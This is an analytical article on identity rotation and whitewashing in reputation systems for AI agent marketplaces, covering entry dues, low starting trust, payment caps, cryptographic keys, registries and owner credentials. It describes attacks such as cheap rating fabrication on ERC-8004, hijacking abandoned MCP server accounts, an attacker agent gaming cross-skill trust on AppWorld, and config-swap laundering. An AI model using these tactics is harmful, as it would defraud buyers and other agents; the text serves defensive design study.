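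## Making new names start with little trust

A buyer that can't tell renamed cheats from genuine newcomers can protect itself by distrusting both, but honest newcomers are then worse off because of what the cheats did.

### How rotation spoils the pool of strangers

Suppose 90 honest sellers and 10 cheats enter a market. If each uses one name, 90% of the new names belong to honest sellers. If each cheat enters ten times, using a new name each time, there are 190 new names and only 47% belong to honest sellers, although the number of cheats is the same.

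Whether a buyer should still deal with strangers depends on what it can gain and lose. Let *v* be its gain from an honest stranger and *l* its loss to a dishonest one. With *H* honest newcomers and *C* cheats who each use *n* names, dealing with strangers pays on average if

*H* × *v* > *n* × *C* × *l*

The buyer should therefore refuse all strangers once *n* is above (*H* ÷ *C*) × (*v* ÷ *l*). The table applies this to the market with 90 honest sellers and 10 cheats.

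| Names per cheat | Honest share of new names | Largest loss per cheat that a buyer can bear, if an honest stranger brings a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.9 |

The gain *v* is only what a stranger offers beyond the sellers the buyer already knows. The investment firm's agent has an honest price feed, so a second one is worth little, and it may do best to refuse strangers even when most of them are honest. A buyer without a good supplier has more to gain, because it can keep buying from an honest seller and drop a cheat. If it would buy 20 times from an honest newcomer but only once under each name a cheat uses, and gains as much from a good purchase as it loses on a bad one, strangers are worth trying until each cheat uses 180 names.

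This calculation also suggests that, under the Beta rule, an agent's starting trust should match the share of new names that are honest, and its threshold should be *l* ÷ (*v* + *l*). The firm's threshold of 0.5 is right if gains and losses are equal. But its starting trust of 0.67 is too high once each cheat enters ten times. Correcting it to 0.47 would put it below the threshold, so the agent would stop buying from strangers.

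If names are free, cheats can keep entering for as long as buyers accept strangers, and the honest share falls until buyers stop.

### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation can survive in these conditions. In their model, the members of a large community pair off at random in every period. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do, and earns the following:

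| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A player always earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

After each period, a fraction *α* of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive, so a player stays for 1/*α* periods on average. Nobody knows in advance when they will leave. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but a player can take a new identifier at any time for free.

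If identifiers were permanent, a mild rule would be enough to deter cheating. Players would cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A cheat would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next period, when its partner defected. If players can change identifiers freely, the cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid the loss.

A much harsher rule could still work in theory. If all players stopped cooperating forever after a single defection, nobody would want to defect. But one accidental defection would then end all cooperation, and Friedman and Resnick assume that players occasionally make such mistakes. A few players who enjoy causing trouble would have the same effect.

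The community can instead treat newcomers worse than established players. A newcomer cooperates when it meets an established player, but the established player defects with probability *q*. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established players. If a player breaks these rules, other players always defect against it until it takes a new name, and then they treat it as a newcomer again.

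The dues must be just high enough to deter an established player from cheating. Cheating gains it 1. With probability 1 − *α* it is still in the community in the next period, now as a newcomer. If it meets an established player who collects dues, it loses 2. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the 1 it could have gained by collecting dues itself. In a large community where mistakes are rare, cheating therefore doesn't pay if

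(1 − *α*) × *q* × [2(1 − *α*) + *α*] ≥ 1

The smallest *q* that satisfies this is 1 ÷ [(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)]. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, established players must defect in 58% of their meetings with newcomers.

The average payoff per period is then

1 − *α* ÷ (2 − *α*)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. The community loses 0.5% of the possible value if 1% of players leave in each period, 5% if 10% leave, and 11% if 20% leave. Over its whole stay, a player loses a little more than half of what one period of mutual cooperation is worth. It pays at the start and recovers part of the cost later by collecting dues from others.

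### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable set of strategies can noticeably improve on this result when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. In their proof, established players must be better off than newcomers by enough that nobody wants to cheat and start again. Somebody has to defect to create this gap, and each defection against a cooperating player destroys 1 unit of value.

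The least wasteful way to create a payoff gap between established players and newcomers is for established players to defect against newcomers. The established player gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, which widens the gap by 3. If newcomers defect against one another instead, the established players gain nothing, so the community loses more value to create the same gap. For this reason, Friedman and Resnick conclude that schemes in which newcomers begin with low-stakes dealings are less efficient than dues.

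Waiving newcomers' dues whenever nobody defected in the previous period would rarely spare them in a large population, because somebody defects by mistake in almost every period. If dues instead rise with the total number of defections, one extra defection barely changes them, so a player deciding whether to cheat can ignore that effect.

Newcomers in real markets also have to accept worse terms. Friedman and Resnick mention that new eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and that game-card traders with no reputation must send their card first. The five-period wait in the earlier break-even example works the same way, except that nobody receives what the newcomer loses.

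### Entry fees

A community can charge newcomers an entry fee instead of treating them poorly until they earn trust. A cheat that returns under a new name must pay again, so established members can treat newcomers well. If the community divides the fees equally among its members, no value is lost, and a member who stays for an average time gets back as much as it paid.

Friedman and Resnick point out that if members share the fees, some may stay only to collect them, and people who expect to leave soon will not recover what they paid. If the community gives the money away or the market's owner keeps it, both problems disappear, but the fee then keeps poorer members out.

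In their example, a tenth of the players leave in each period, and money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1, so the fee must be more than 100 to deter rich players from cheating and returning under new names. But a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from its entire stay, so it would never join at that price.

Markets for software agents could have the same problem. A seller of price tables at one cent each would need 500 sales to earn back a $5 fee, while an operator planning a large theft would hardly notice the fee.

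Slow registration works like a fee, but it wastes the time people spend on it. A stake costs an honest seller less than a fee because the seller can get it back, but someone must decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once.

### Low starting trust

Most trust systems charge no dues or fees, but their designers can choose how much trust a new name receives. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (Gupta and Singh, 2013) calculates how low that initial trust must be in a file-sharing network. In its model, a computer's reputation is the share of requests it has fulfilled, and computers with better reputations receive more help. A cheat never helps anyone and takes a new name after every round.

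If the average reputation is 0.5, honest computers eventually do better than such a cheat only if the starting reputation is at most about 0.036. By the model's formula, an honest newcomer then gets about 10% of what it asks for in its first round, compared with 62% for a member with an average reputation. From the second round, its reputation reflects its own conduct and it gets about 71%. The low starting reputation holds a newcomer back for longer in a market where it has to wait for its first customer.

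Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues found in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (2006) that penalising all newcomers works in many situations and seriously harms performance only when turnover is high. This agrees with Friedman and Resnick's formula, in which the loss from dues rises with the share of players who leave.

The best starting level of trust also depends on how hard it is to get a new name. In *Social Norms for Online Communities*, Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011) modelled a community whose members do favours for one another and have reputations from 0 to 3. A higher starting reputation increased total welfare because newcomers were better off, but it also made renaming more attractive. Starting newcomers at 3 was best only if favours took little effort. When favours took more effort, the best starting reputation was usually 0. Making new names harder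 to get allowed the community to give newcomers more trust.

### Starting trust that responds to re-entry

A fixed low starting trust penalises newcomers even when nobody is renaming. Gupta and Singh therefore proposed lowering it only when re-entry seems to be common:

starting trust = (1 − *W* ÷ *W*ₘₐₓ)² × *R*ₘₐₓ

Here *W* is the estimated level of re-entry, *W*ₘₐₓ is its recent maximum and *R*ₘₐₓ is the starting trust when there is no re-entry. The system also sets a minimum. If *R*ₘₐₓ is 0.5 and re-entry is at half its recent maximum, a newcomer starts at 0.125.

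Nobody can observe re-entry directly, so each computer estimates it. It counts arrivals in its part of the network, subtracts the network's growth and the number of members who left with good reputations, and treats the remaining arrivals as renamed cheats. Since arrivals minus growth equals departures, the remainder is the number of members who left with poor reputations. An honest newcomer that leaves because nobody will serve it therefore counts as a cheat, and its departure reduces the trust given to the next newcomer.

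Gupta and Singh simulated networks that started with 1,000 to 10,000 computers. After some rounds, few computers were still renaming themselves, even though newcomers received a reasonable starting reputation. The simulation's assumptions made this outcome likely. Each computer had a fixed level of honesty and renamed itself only if the starting reputation was at least as high as that level, and it tried renaming less often if earlier attempts had failed.

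Cheats could also keep the estimate low by taking turns to re-enter. Gupta and Singh argue that such an agreement would collapse, because each cheat would gain by re-entering more often than agreed. But they assume that each cheat decides separately, whereas one operator with a hundred names can spread out its re-entries without any agreement. An operator could also abandon names with poor records to reduce the trust that its new competitors receive.

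*Resource Allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Singha, Gupta and Singh, 2015) uses a gentler rule that lowers a newcomer's starting reputation in proportion to the share of members who left with poor reputations. If 10% did, a newcomer starts with 10% less. In the paper's simulations, newcomers who started with less took longer to reach full service. Under either rule, an honest newcomer's treatment depends on how many suspected cheats left shortly before it arrived.

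### Small first deals

A buyer can also accept strangers but limit how much it risks on them. Suppose it starts with a one-cent purchase and doubles its limit after every good delivery. A new seller needs ten good deliveries before it can make a sale of $10.24. If it cheats on that sale, it takes about as much as the $10.23 it has already sold honestly.

This makes quick rotation unprofitable if a name costs more than a cent. It doesn't stop a patient cheat, which earns a normal profit on the ten honest sales and can repeat the process under another name. Honest newcomers also lose business, since a seller that could have made ten sales at $10.24 each makes only a tenth of that revenue.

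The method is most useful for expensive purchases. In the x402 market, where the median payment is one cent, most first deals are already as small as they can reasonably be. The main risk there may come from the buyer acting on false data, and a price limit does not control that risk.

### AgentValve's limit on money at risk

If each stranger gets a separate small limit, an operator with a thousand names gets a thousand of them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system that instead limits the total amount honest agents can have at risk with all dishonest agents combined.

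AgentValve represents trust as a network of one-way links. A link from agent A to agent B with a capacity of $10 means A's trust in B can support payments of up to $10. An agent can also pay someone it has no direct link to, if a chain of links connects them and every link has enough free capacity. The system can split a large payment across several chains.

A payment goes through these steps:

1. The buyer finds one or more chains to the seller that can carry the full amount. A program on the blockchain checks them and rejects the payment if any link has too little free capacity.
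2. The program sends the money to the seller and reserves the same amount of capacity along the chains, so no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the program frees the reserved capacity and adds the payment's value to the direct link from the buyer to the seller.
4. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears permanently. If the buyer gives neutral feedback or none before the deadline, the program frees the capacity without adding any.

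If all agents are divided into an honest group and a dishonest group, every payment from the honest group to the dishonest one must cross a link between them. If there are only two such links, each with a capacity of $10, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. The dishonest agents can create thousands of identities that declare unlimited trust in one another, but this only adds links within their own group, which doesn't raise the limit.

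To get its first capacity, a new seller pays a fee that it can't recover and receives an equal amount of capacity from one of a few agents that the system trusts from the start. If the operator of Ferrow Data pays $5 to enter as Linden Quotes, buyers can initially risk at most $5 on the new name. If the operator takes that $5 and the buyers complain, it has gained nothing and must pay again for the next name. Splitting the fee among several names doesn't help, because their combined capacity is still $5.

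An honest newcomer pays the same fee, and its sales are small until satisfied buyers extend more trust to it. It may also lose customers who have no suitable chain of links to it. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments. No combination of chains had enough capacity for 44 of them. Even with chains of up to ten links, the system accepted only 50. With the same settings, it accepted every payment in a larger and denser artificial network.

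The researchers also added up to 10,000 false identities behind a dishonest group. The money at risk stayed at its original limit, while two simpler systems that set payment limits from public ratings allowed 10,000 times as much. This confirms that the software follows the rule, but the comparison is little help in estimating how much a real attacker would steal, because the simpler systems had no cap.

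Processing a payment over a direct link on Ethereum would cost about $0.04 to $0.21, not including posting feedback. This is reasonable for a $20 purchase but is 4 to 21 times the price of a typical one-cent purchase.

The guarantee applies to one moment and does not limit total losses over time. If Linden Quotes first delivers accurate prices, its capacity grows and it can later take more than its fee. If a buyer doesn't notice false prices before the deadline, the capacity becomes free again and the seller can cheat the next buyer. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice but keeps capacity out of use for longer.

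Malicious buyers can also use complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes them pay honest sellers first and limits the damage to a multiple of what they have paid. The multiple is one less than the maximum number of links in a chain, so chains of up to ten links allow up to nine dollars of damage per dollar paid. Shorter chains reduce this damage but would have blocked more of the payments in the test. A malicious buyer can also reserve capacity, wait for the deadline without giving feedback, and then reserve it again.

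### The zero-evidence gate

A new name can sometimes get around low starting trust by earning a good record in something easy. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied this in systems that send each task to the agent with the best record for the skill it requires. An agent may have few results for a particular skill, so these systems also count its results for related skills, at a lower weight. With one related skill, the estimate is

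trust = (*m* × *s* + *β* × *n* × *r*) ÷ (*m* + *β* × *n*)

Here *m* is the number of tasks the agent has done in the required skill, and *s* is its average score on them. In the related skill, *n* is the number of tasks it has done, *r* is its average score, and *β* is the weight of each of these tasks.

If the agent has never tried the required skill, *m* is zero and the estimate reduces to *r*. The weight *β* and the number of tasks *n* cancel out, so a single perfect result in an easy skill gives an agent a perfect estimate in a hard one. Limiting the number of easy tasks or reducing the weight therefore doesn't change the estimate.

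Xia and Wang tested this with published results from 14 AI agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. They added an attacker with perfect results in a note-taking app and no ability in a phone app. With *β* at 0.1, the system sent the phone tasks to the attacker. Regret, the ability lost by choosing the wrong agent, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One version of the attacker discarded a bad history and returned under a new identity with eight note-taking results, and it also succeeded. Another attacker, which had phone results on its record as well, did not succeed at this weight because its failures lowered the estimate. Rotation removes such failures from the record.

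The successful defence was a zero-evidence gate, which ignores results from related skills until an agent has attempted at least one task in the required skill. It reduced regret to zero against attackers with no phone results. Weighting related-skill results by how closely the two skills were related did not help, because agents that were good at note-taking did tend to be good with the phone app.

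An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task and failing it. After that failure, it needed 64 perfect note-taking results to win phone tasks again. After two or more failures, even 64 were not enough. If the system updates its records after every task, an attacker that wins one phone task this way and fails it will lose the next one. With the gate, each identity needs 64 easy successes and a failure to steal one task, instead of a single easy success.

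The gate makes it harder for honest agents to move into a new kind of work. An agent with an excellent note-taking record gets no credit for that record when it applies for its first phone task, so somebody must give it a trial. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, because all 14 honest agents had already attempted phone tasks.

The gate also depends on a program that can check whether a task succeeded, and such checks are harder for work such as writing or translation. An operator that can automate 64 easy tasks can prepare many identities in advance, then use each one to take a single task that the operator cannot do. Xia and Wang write that they "do not claim Sybil-resistance".

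## Tying a name to a key, a registry or a responsible owner

Low starting trust, fees and spending limits reduce what a cheat can take under each name. Another approach is to make names harder to replace by tying each to a cryptographic key, an entry in a public registry, or a person or firm that is responsible for the agent.

### What a key proves

A cryptographic key pair has a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. To check that a seller is the one it dealt with last week, the investment firm's agent sends a random number. The seller signs the number with its private key, and the agent checks the signature against the public key in its notes.

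A valid signature proves that the same key holder has returned, but not that the holder is honest or has no other keys. Keys stop a stranger from posing as the firm's trusted price feed. But a computer can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second, so the operator of Ferrow Data can make a second pair for Linden Quotes and sign correctly with it every time.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) make this boundary precise. They give each AI agent a decentralised identifier (DID), a label that is computed from a public key and that its holder can create without asking any authority. They also add a fingerprint of the agent's model and settings, measurements of its behaviour, and a signed link to its owner. They then prove three theorems.

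| Subject | What the theorem guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Without an agent's private key, an attacker has a negligible chance of passing as that agent | The attacker can register an agent of its own |
| Model swapping | Monitoring detects a replaced model if its measured behaviour shifts by more than a set tolerance | The new model may behave the same on everything measured |
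| Authorisation | The agent's wallet acts only within the permissions its owner has granted and not withdrawn | The owner may be dishonest |

The impersonation proof has two cases. If an attacker presents another agent's identifier, it has to forge a signature, which is practically impossible. If it presents its own identifier, it passes the check only as itself, not as the other agent. Rotation falls under the second case, since Linden Quotes never claims to be anyone else.

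Ramil and colleagues call the theorem "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but explain in a remark that it doesn't cover the mass creation of new identities. To prevent that, they rely on the network fee for registering an agent, which they call prohibitively expensive at high volume without giving a figure. They also assume that attackers "are able to register valid DIDs and fork models at negligible cost", which can't be true of an attacker deterred by the fee.

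The theorem about swapped models would not expose Ferrow Data either, because the monitor in its worked example checks response time, and made-up prices can arrive as quickly as real ones. The agent in the example usually responds in 200 milliseconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if that time shifts by more than 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm and one of 230 doesn't.

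### Changing a key and keeping the record

An honest firm sometimes has to replace its key, for example after a theft. If buyers file their records under the key, the firm loses its history and looks like a newcomer.

Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, solves this with a log of signed entries that nobody can alter or delete. It works as follows:

1. The seller creates a key pair and derives a permanent identifier from it. It signs the first log entry, which includes a fingerprint of the public key it will use next.
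2. To change keys, the seller adds an entry that reveals the next key, signs it with that key, and includes a fingerprint of the one after.
3. The buyer checks that the new key matches the fingerprint and keeps using the same identifier, so the record carries over.

The owner uses the current key to endorse the next one in advance, so a thief who steals only the current key can't take over the identifier by switching to their own key.

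A seller can also change its display name this way. If the operator of Ferrow Data renamed it Linden Quotes under the same identifier, an agent that files its notes by identifier would still find the warning. But the operator doesn't have to continue the old log and can start another without telling anyone.

KERI therefore helps firms that want to keep their records, but this can leave a larger share of cheats among unfamiliar sellers. In the earlier market of 90 honest sellers and 10 cheats with ten names each, 47% of new names belonged to honest sellers. If 30 of those honest sellers were old firms with new names, a signed log would let them keep their records. Only 60 of the remaining 160 new names, or 38%, would then belong to honest sellers, so buyers would have more reason to distrust unfamiliar sellers.

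### Account names that pass to strangers

In some tool registries, an old name can also come to refer to a new operator. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 listings of MCP servers from six registries in mid-2025. Four of the registries host almost none of the software and instead link to it, and 99% of those links lead to the code-hosting site GitHub.

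Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which pointed to GitHub account names that anyone could register, because GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. A stranger could take such a name, recreate the missing server with malicious contents and receive visitors from the original listing.

Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. GitHub redirects the old account name to the new one, but stops if somebody else claims the old name and recreates the software there. Li and Gao found 304 listings that strangers could hijack this way. In 139 cases, a registry also had a newer listing for a server of the same name under the developer's new account, so users could easily pick the outdated listing.

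Li and Gao counted opportunities for hijacking. They didn't look for completed hijackings or claim any accounts themselves. Their figures show that an agent can apply a good record to the wrong party as well as lose track of a bad one. If the firm's agent has noted that a tool from a certain account is reliable, the note will apply to whoever holds the account now. An innocent developer who takes over an abandoned name could inherit a warning about the previous holder.

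Keys are a good remedy here, because an agent that stored the original developer's public key would notice that the new account holder couldn't produce signatures that match it. This fails if the thief also gets the private key. Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had published by mistake in their set-up examples, five of them still valid. Someone with a valid token could change a server's contents without changing its account, and could also sign the changes if the developer kept the signing key in the same place.

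### What a public registry adds

Public registries such as ERC-8004 let every buyer see the same identifiers and ratings. Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May, covering 173,473 identities and 155,300 ratings.

Few of the identities belong to working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

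Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some reviewers might have made real purchases without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for payments of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent one, to any recipient. Even an attached proof is weak evidence, because the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a supposed proof of payment came from reviewers flagged as Sybils, the same share as among ratings without evidence.

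Fabricating a reputation is correspondingly cheap. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings that raises the average to a target *τ* is

*n* × (*τ* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *τ*), rounded up

An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more rating of 100 to raise its average to 90. The median agent on each blockchain also needed only one more rating, so fabricating a good score typically costs as much as a single rating, from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. By comparison, the median agent with traceable income on Base had received $0.70 in payments.

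The registry doesn't limit ratings to the range from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

The ERC-8004 specification warns against using the plain average and relies on buyers to select reviewers they trust, but it doesn't give a method for choosing them. If a buyer uses the average anyway, the operator of Ferrow Data can hide that Linden Quotes is new by giving it one perfect rating from a second wallet, which results in a score of 100.

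Registering a new identity carries a separate fee from leaving a rating. Xiong and colleagues recorded the network fee for each registration but report no typical figure. If registration cost ten times as much as a rating, a new identity would cost about three cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum. In the earlier example with 100 buyers and one-cent sales, either fee would make rotation unprofitable only if the buyers shared their ratings. The fee would be negligible for a seller of anything more expensive.

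An operator can also leave its record behind by moving to another blockchain. Each blockchain keeps its own ratings, and any link between an agent's registrations rests on the agent's own unverified statement. Only 629 agents declared registrations on more than one main network. For the 159 rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores on the two were practically uncorrelated.

### Binding an agent to its owner

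Xiong and colleagues recommend, among other changes, limiting reviewers' influence per person or firm instead of per address. Buyers could likewise file what they learn about a seller under its owner. An issuer, such as a bank or a marketplace, would check the owner's passport or company registration and sign a credential that links the owner to the selling agent's key. If the operator of Ferrow Data then started Linden Quotes, a buyer's agent could look up the owner and find the old warning about Ferrow Data.

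Governments are interested in this approach. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists "Traceable Identity" second among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in an initiative it announced in February 2026.

Filing records under owners also tightens the Beta rule's limit of *k* deals for each of *N* names, because *N* becomes the number of owners the operator can pass itself off as, however many agents it runs. Owner credentials would show which supplier controls each option, information that the bandit method of Shin and colleagues requires.

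The link between an agent and its owner is only as strong as the owner's own identity. In the system of Ramil and colleagues, owners can identify themselves with an email address or a decentralized identifier (DID), both of which are easy to replace. An operator could register her next agent under a second DID and appear to be a different owner. To prevent this, the owner's identity has to be tied to something that is hard to get more than one of, such as a passport.

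Companies are less scarce than people. If forming one costs $100, an operator needs 10,000 one-cent sales to pay for a fresh start. That cost protects buyers of cheap data but not the clients of a firm that handles large sums. To prevent fresh starts, buyers would have to file records under the people who control a company.

Knowing the owner also gives a cheated buyer somebody to sue, but Ramil and colleagues note that their system can't force the owner to pay anything beyond money already deposited as a stake. Nobody would sue over a one-cent purchase, so the main benefit there is that other buyers can avoid the same owner.

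Recording all of an owner's services under one score can also be unfair or uninformative. A large firm may run a reliable price feed and a poor translation service, and a single score would mislead buyers about both. Buyers can keep a separate record for each service and use the owner's overall record to set their initial trust in a new one.

### One identifier per person

Owner credentials normally reveal who runs an agent. Friedman and Resnick proposed an alternative in which each person can get only one identifier per community, but nobody, including the issuer, can tell which identifier belongs to whom.

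Their method uses a blind signature, which lets an issuer sign something without seeing it. In one common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It signs a number by raising it to the power *d* and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. Raising the signature to the power *e* and again keeping the remainder gives back the original number, so anyone can check the signature.

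A person with a public key *K* then does the following:

1. The person picks a random number *r* and sends the issuer *K* × *r*ᵉ, which hides *K*.
2. The issuer checks the person's papers and its list of people who already have an identifier in this community. If the person isn't on the list, it adds them and signs the hidden number. The result equals *K*ᵈ × *r*.
3. The person divides by *r*. This leaves *K*ᵈ, a valid signature on a key that the issuer has never seen.

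With unrealistically small numbers, let *n* be 33, *e* be 3 and *d* be 7. A person with key 5 picks *r* = 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the person halves this to get 14. Anyone can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the person's key.

The issuer gives each person a different identifier in each community, so someone can take part in a price-data market and a support group without anyone connecting the two. Within each community, a cheat can't come back as a newcomer, so honest newcomers don't have to accept worse treatment until they've earned trust.

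In a market of software agents, the limit would apply to the people who run them. One person could run a hundred agents under a single identifier, and all of them would share that identifier's record.

Lost keys are hard to replace safely because the issuer doesn't know which identifier a person holds, so it can't cancel the old one before issuing another. If it replaces keys on request, a cheat can get a new identifier by claiming to have lost its key. Preparing the next key in advance, as in KERI, helps an owner who loses the current key but still has the next one.

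People can also sell or lend their identifiers. If someone who doesn't plan to trade will give theirs up for $20, a cheat can get a new name for $20. That is far more than a new wallet costs, but it doesn't stop a cheat who is willing to pay.

### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer's power

Credentials that name the owner create a list of who sells what to whom, which can leak or attract a government's interest. Monitoring an agent's behaviour reveals more than these credentials do. Ramil and colleagues warn that published response times and decision records could help competitors reconstruct a trading strategy. They suggest using zero-knowledge proofs in future systems to show that a measurement meets a rule without revealing the measurement.

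A blind signature hides the owner's name but doesn't fully protect privacy, because a permanent identifier still keeps people from leaving their past behind in any community where they have made a mistake. People sometimes have good reasons to do so. Letting the record fade, as ratings do in Cairn, restores some of that freedom but also lets cheats back in.

Some honest people have no documents that an issuer will accept. A market can still admit them on the poor terms it gives strangers, but those terms get worse as more honest sellers obtain credentials. Suppose 85 of the 90 honest sellers in the earlier market have credentials and the cheats don't. The other five then share the pool of strangers with 100 names used by cheats. Fewer than 5% of the names in the pool belong to honest sellers, so most buyers would do best to refuse all strangers.

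An issuer of identity credentials also gains power over everyone who depends on it. It could raise its price, refuse an applicant or withdraw a credential. Domain name owners already depend on an administrator in this way, and they pay a yearly fee. Smith calls the holder of such an identifier "merely a renter", whose investment in a good name is only as safe as the administrator's permission and competence.

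Smith proposes letting people create their own identifiers, which frees them from the issuer but also removes any limit on how many they create. Enforcing a limit requires somebody to check that a person hasn't already received an identifier, so a system can't easily offer both freedom from an issuer and protection against rotation.

Communities can limit the issuer's power without removing it. If a corrupt issuer sells extra blind signatures, nobody can tell which identifiers are improper. But if the issuer has to publish how many people are on its list, anyone can notice when more identifiers are in use than there are people listed. Having several issuers would give applicants a choice, but the issuers would have to compare their lists, or a cheat could get one identifier from each.

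### When the agent behind the name changes

Even a permanent identifier doesn't guarantee that the agent behind it stays the same. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation can't work for agents built on language models, because an agent's model, instructions, memory and tools can all be replaced while its name and key remain. The identifier therefore names what they call the container, not the contents that determine how the agent behaves.

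Identity rotation, also called clean-slate laundering, is one of three forms of misuse. In config-swap laundering, an operator keeps a well-rated name but quietly replaces the configuration behind it. In fork laundering, an operator copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and benefits from the resemblance. Permanent identifiers address only clean-slate laundering. Attestation, which proves that a label is true, doesn't solve the other two. Mao and colleagues found that it did not reduce harm in TrustFork.

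Hu and colleagues add that punishment has no lasting effect on an agent, since its weights don't change with experience and an operator can replace it with an identical copy in seconds.

The best reply is that the record should describe the operator. The person behind Ferrow Data decides what the tool delivers and keeps the money, whichever model it runs on. If buyers avoid that person's next tool too, cheating costs the operator future income, whether or not the software can learn from punishment. A shop can likewise keep a good reputation after replacing all its staff, because the owner still has something to lose. Yang, Wang and colleagues also found that the merchants they studied stayed honest while their prompts contained a reminder of lost sales, which suggests that an operator can make an agent respond to penalties.

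Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible works when a known operator controls the agent. They argue that it fails when tasks pass through long chains of agents, because the person blamed may have had little control over what happened. They say it fails completely for agents without an owner, such as those created by other agents or abandoned while still running. They expect more agents to fall into these groups. Their argument is strong for such agents but much weaker for a tool like Ferrow Data, whose operator is hidden but in full control.

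One proposed remedy includes configuration binding, which cryptographically links an agent's identifier to its current model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change to these would lead to a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.

This would stop an operator from using an old record to sell a changed product, but the reset could make rotation easier. After two false price tables, the firm's agent trusts Ferrow Data at 0.40 and refuses to buy. If changing one word in a prompt reset the agent's trust to 0.67, the operator could sell two more tables without changing its name. A strict new evaluation might catch this, but somebody would have to pay for one after every update, and honest operators update their agents often. How fine-grained the binding should be is an open problem, according to Hu and colleagues.

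A gentler rule would reduce the weight of the old record without changing the trust score. Suppose a seller has 98 good outcomes and 2 bad ones, for a score of 0.98. When its model changes, the agent divides both counts by ten. The score stays at 0.98, but the next bad outcome lowers it to 0.89 instead of 0.97, so the agent notices a decline sooner. Ferrow Data's score would stay at 0.40, and the agent would still refuse it.

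The agent can apply either rule only if it knows about the change. Ramil and colleagues publish a fingerprint of each agent's model. The operator keeps the weights secret, so buyers can't check the fingerprint against the running model and can only look for a shift in behaviour. Hu and colleagues are more hopeful about cryptographic proofs that a particular configuration is running.

### Operators that refuse to cooperate

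*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that all identity schemes depend on someone being willing to issue or confirm an identity, and that this fails when identification matters most. It gives four cases: open-source models that have no provider, AI companies that are only partly transparent, providers that want to avoid being identified, and countries beyond a regulator's reach.

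In a market, buyers can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a credential, or offer them only the small first deals that strangers get. If the operator of Ferrow Data wants customers, it must then either accept a lasting record or trade on poor terms, even if it would rather not be identified.

Tying a name to a key, a registry or a responsible owner depends on the buyer being free to refuse unidentified sellers. It doesn't help the victim of an agent that breaks into a computer, since the attacker never needed the victim's consent. It is also weak when a buyer urgently needs something that only unidentified sellers offer.

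The position paper's point about providers also applies to issuers. An issuer in a country with weak enforcement could sell credentials to anybody. Buyers could stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but this would shut out honest sellers who have no other issuer.

Even an honest issuer can't prevent an operator from paying somebody else to register as the owner. That person's papers are real, the signature is valid, and the person has never had an identifier before. Buyers who trace the credential find someone who may know nothing about the price tables, and the operator can hire another person when the first has a bad record.

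## Recognising a returning counterparty without relying on its name

An operator that hides behind a hired owner may still collect its money in the same wallet, run the same server and sell the same made-up prices. An agent that compares these details may suspect that Linden Quotes and Ferrow Data have the same operator, even if their registered owners differ. Inferring that two identifiers belong to the same operator is called linking.

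### Features that are harder to change than a name

A feature is good evidence if changing it costs the operator something and honest parties seldom share it. Few features meet both conditions.

| Feature | What changing it costs the operator | How often honest parties share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment account | Almost nothing for a new wallet, more for a bank account that requires an identity check | Rarely, unless a platform collects payments for many sellers |
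| Hosting | The work of moving the server | Very often, because large hosting firms have many customers |
| Code | From a few edits to a full rewrite | Often, because developers copy one another |
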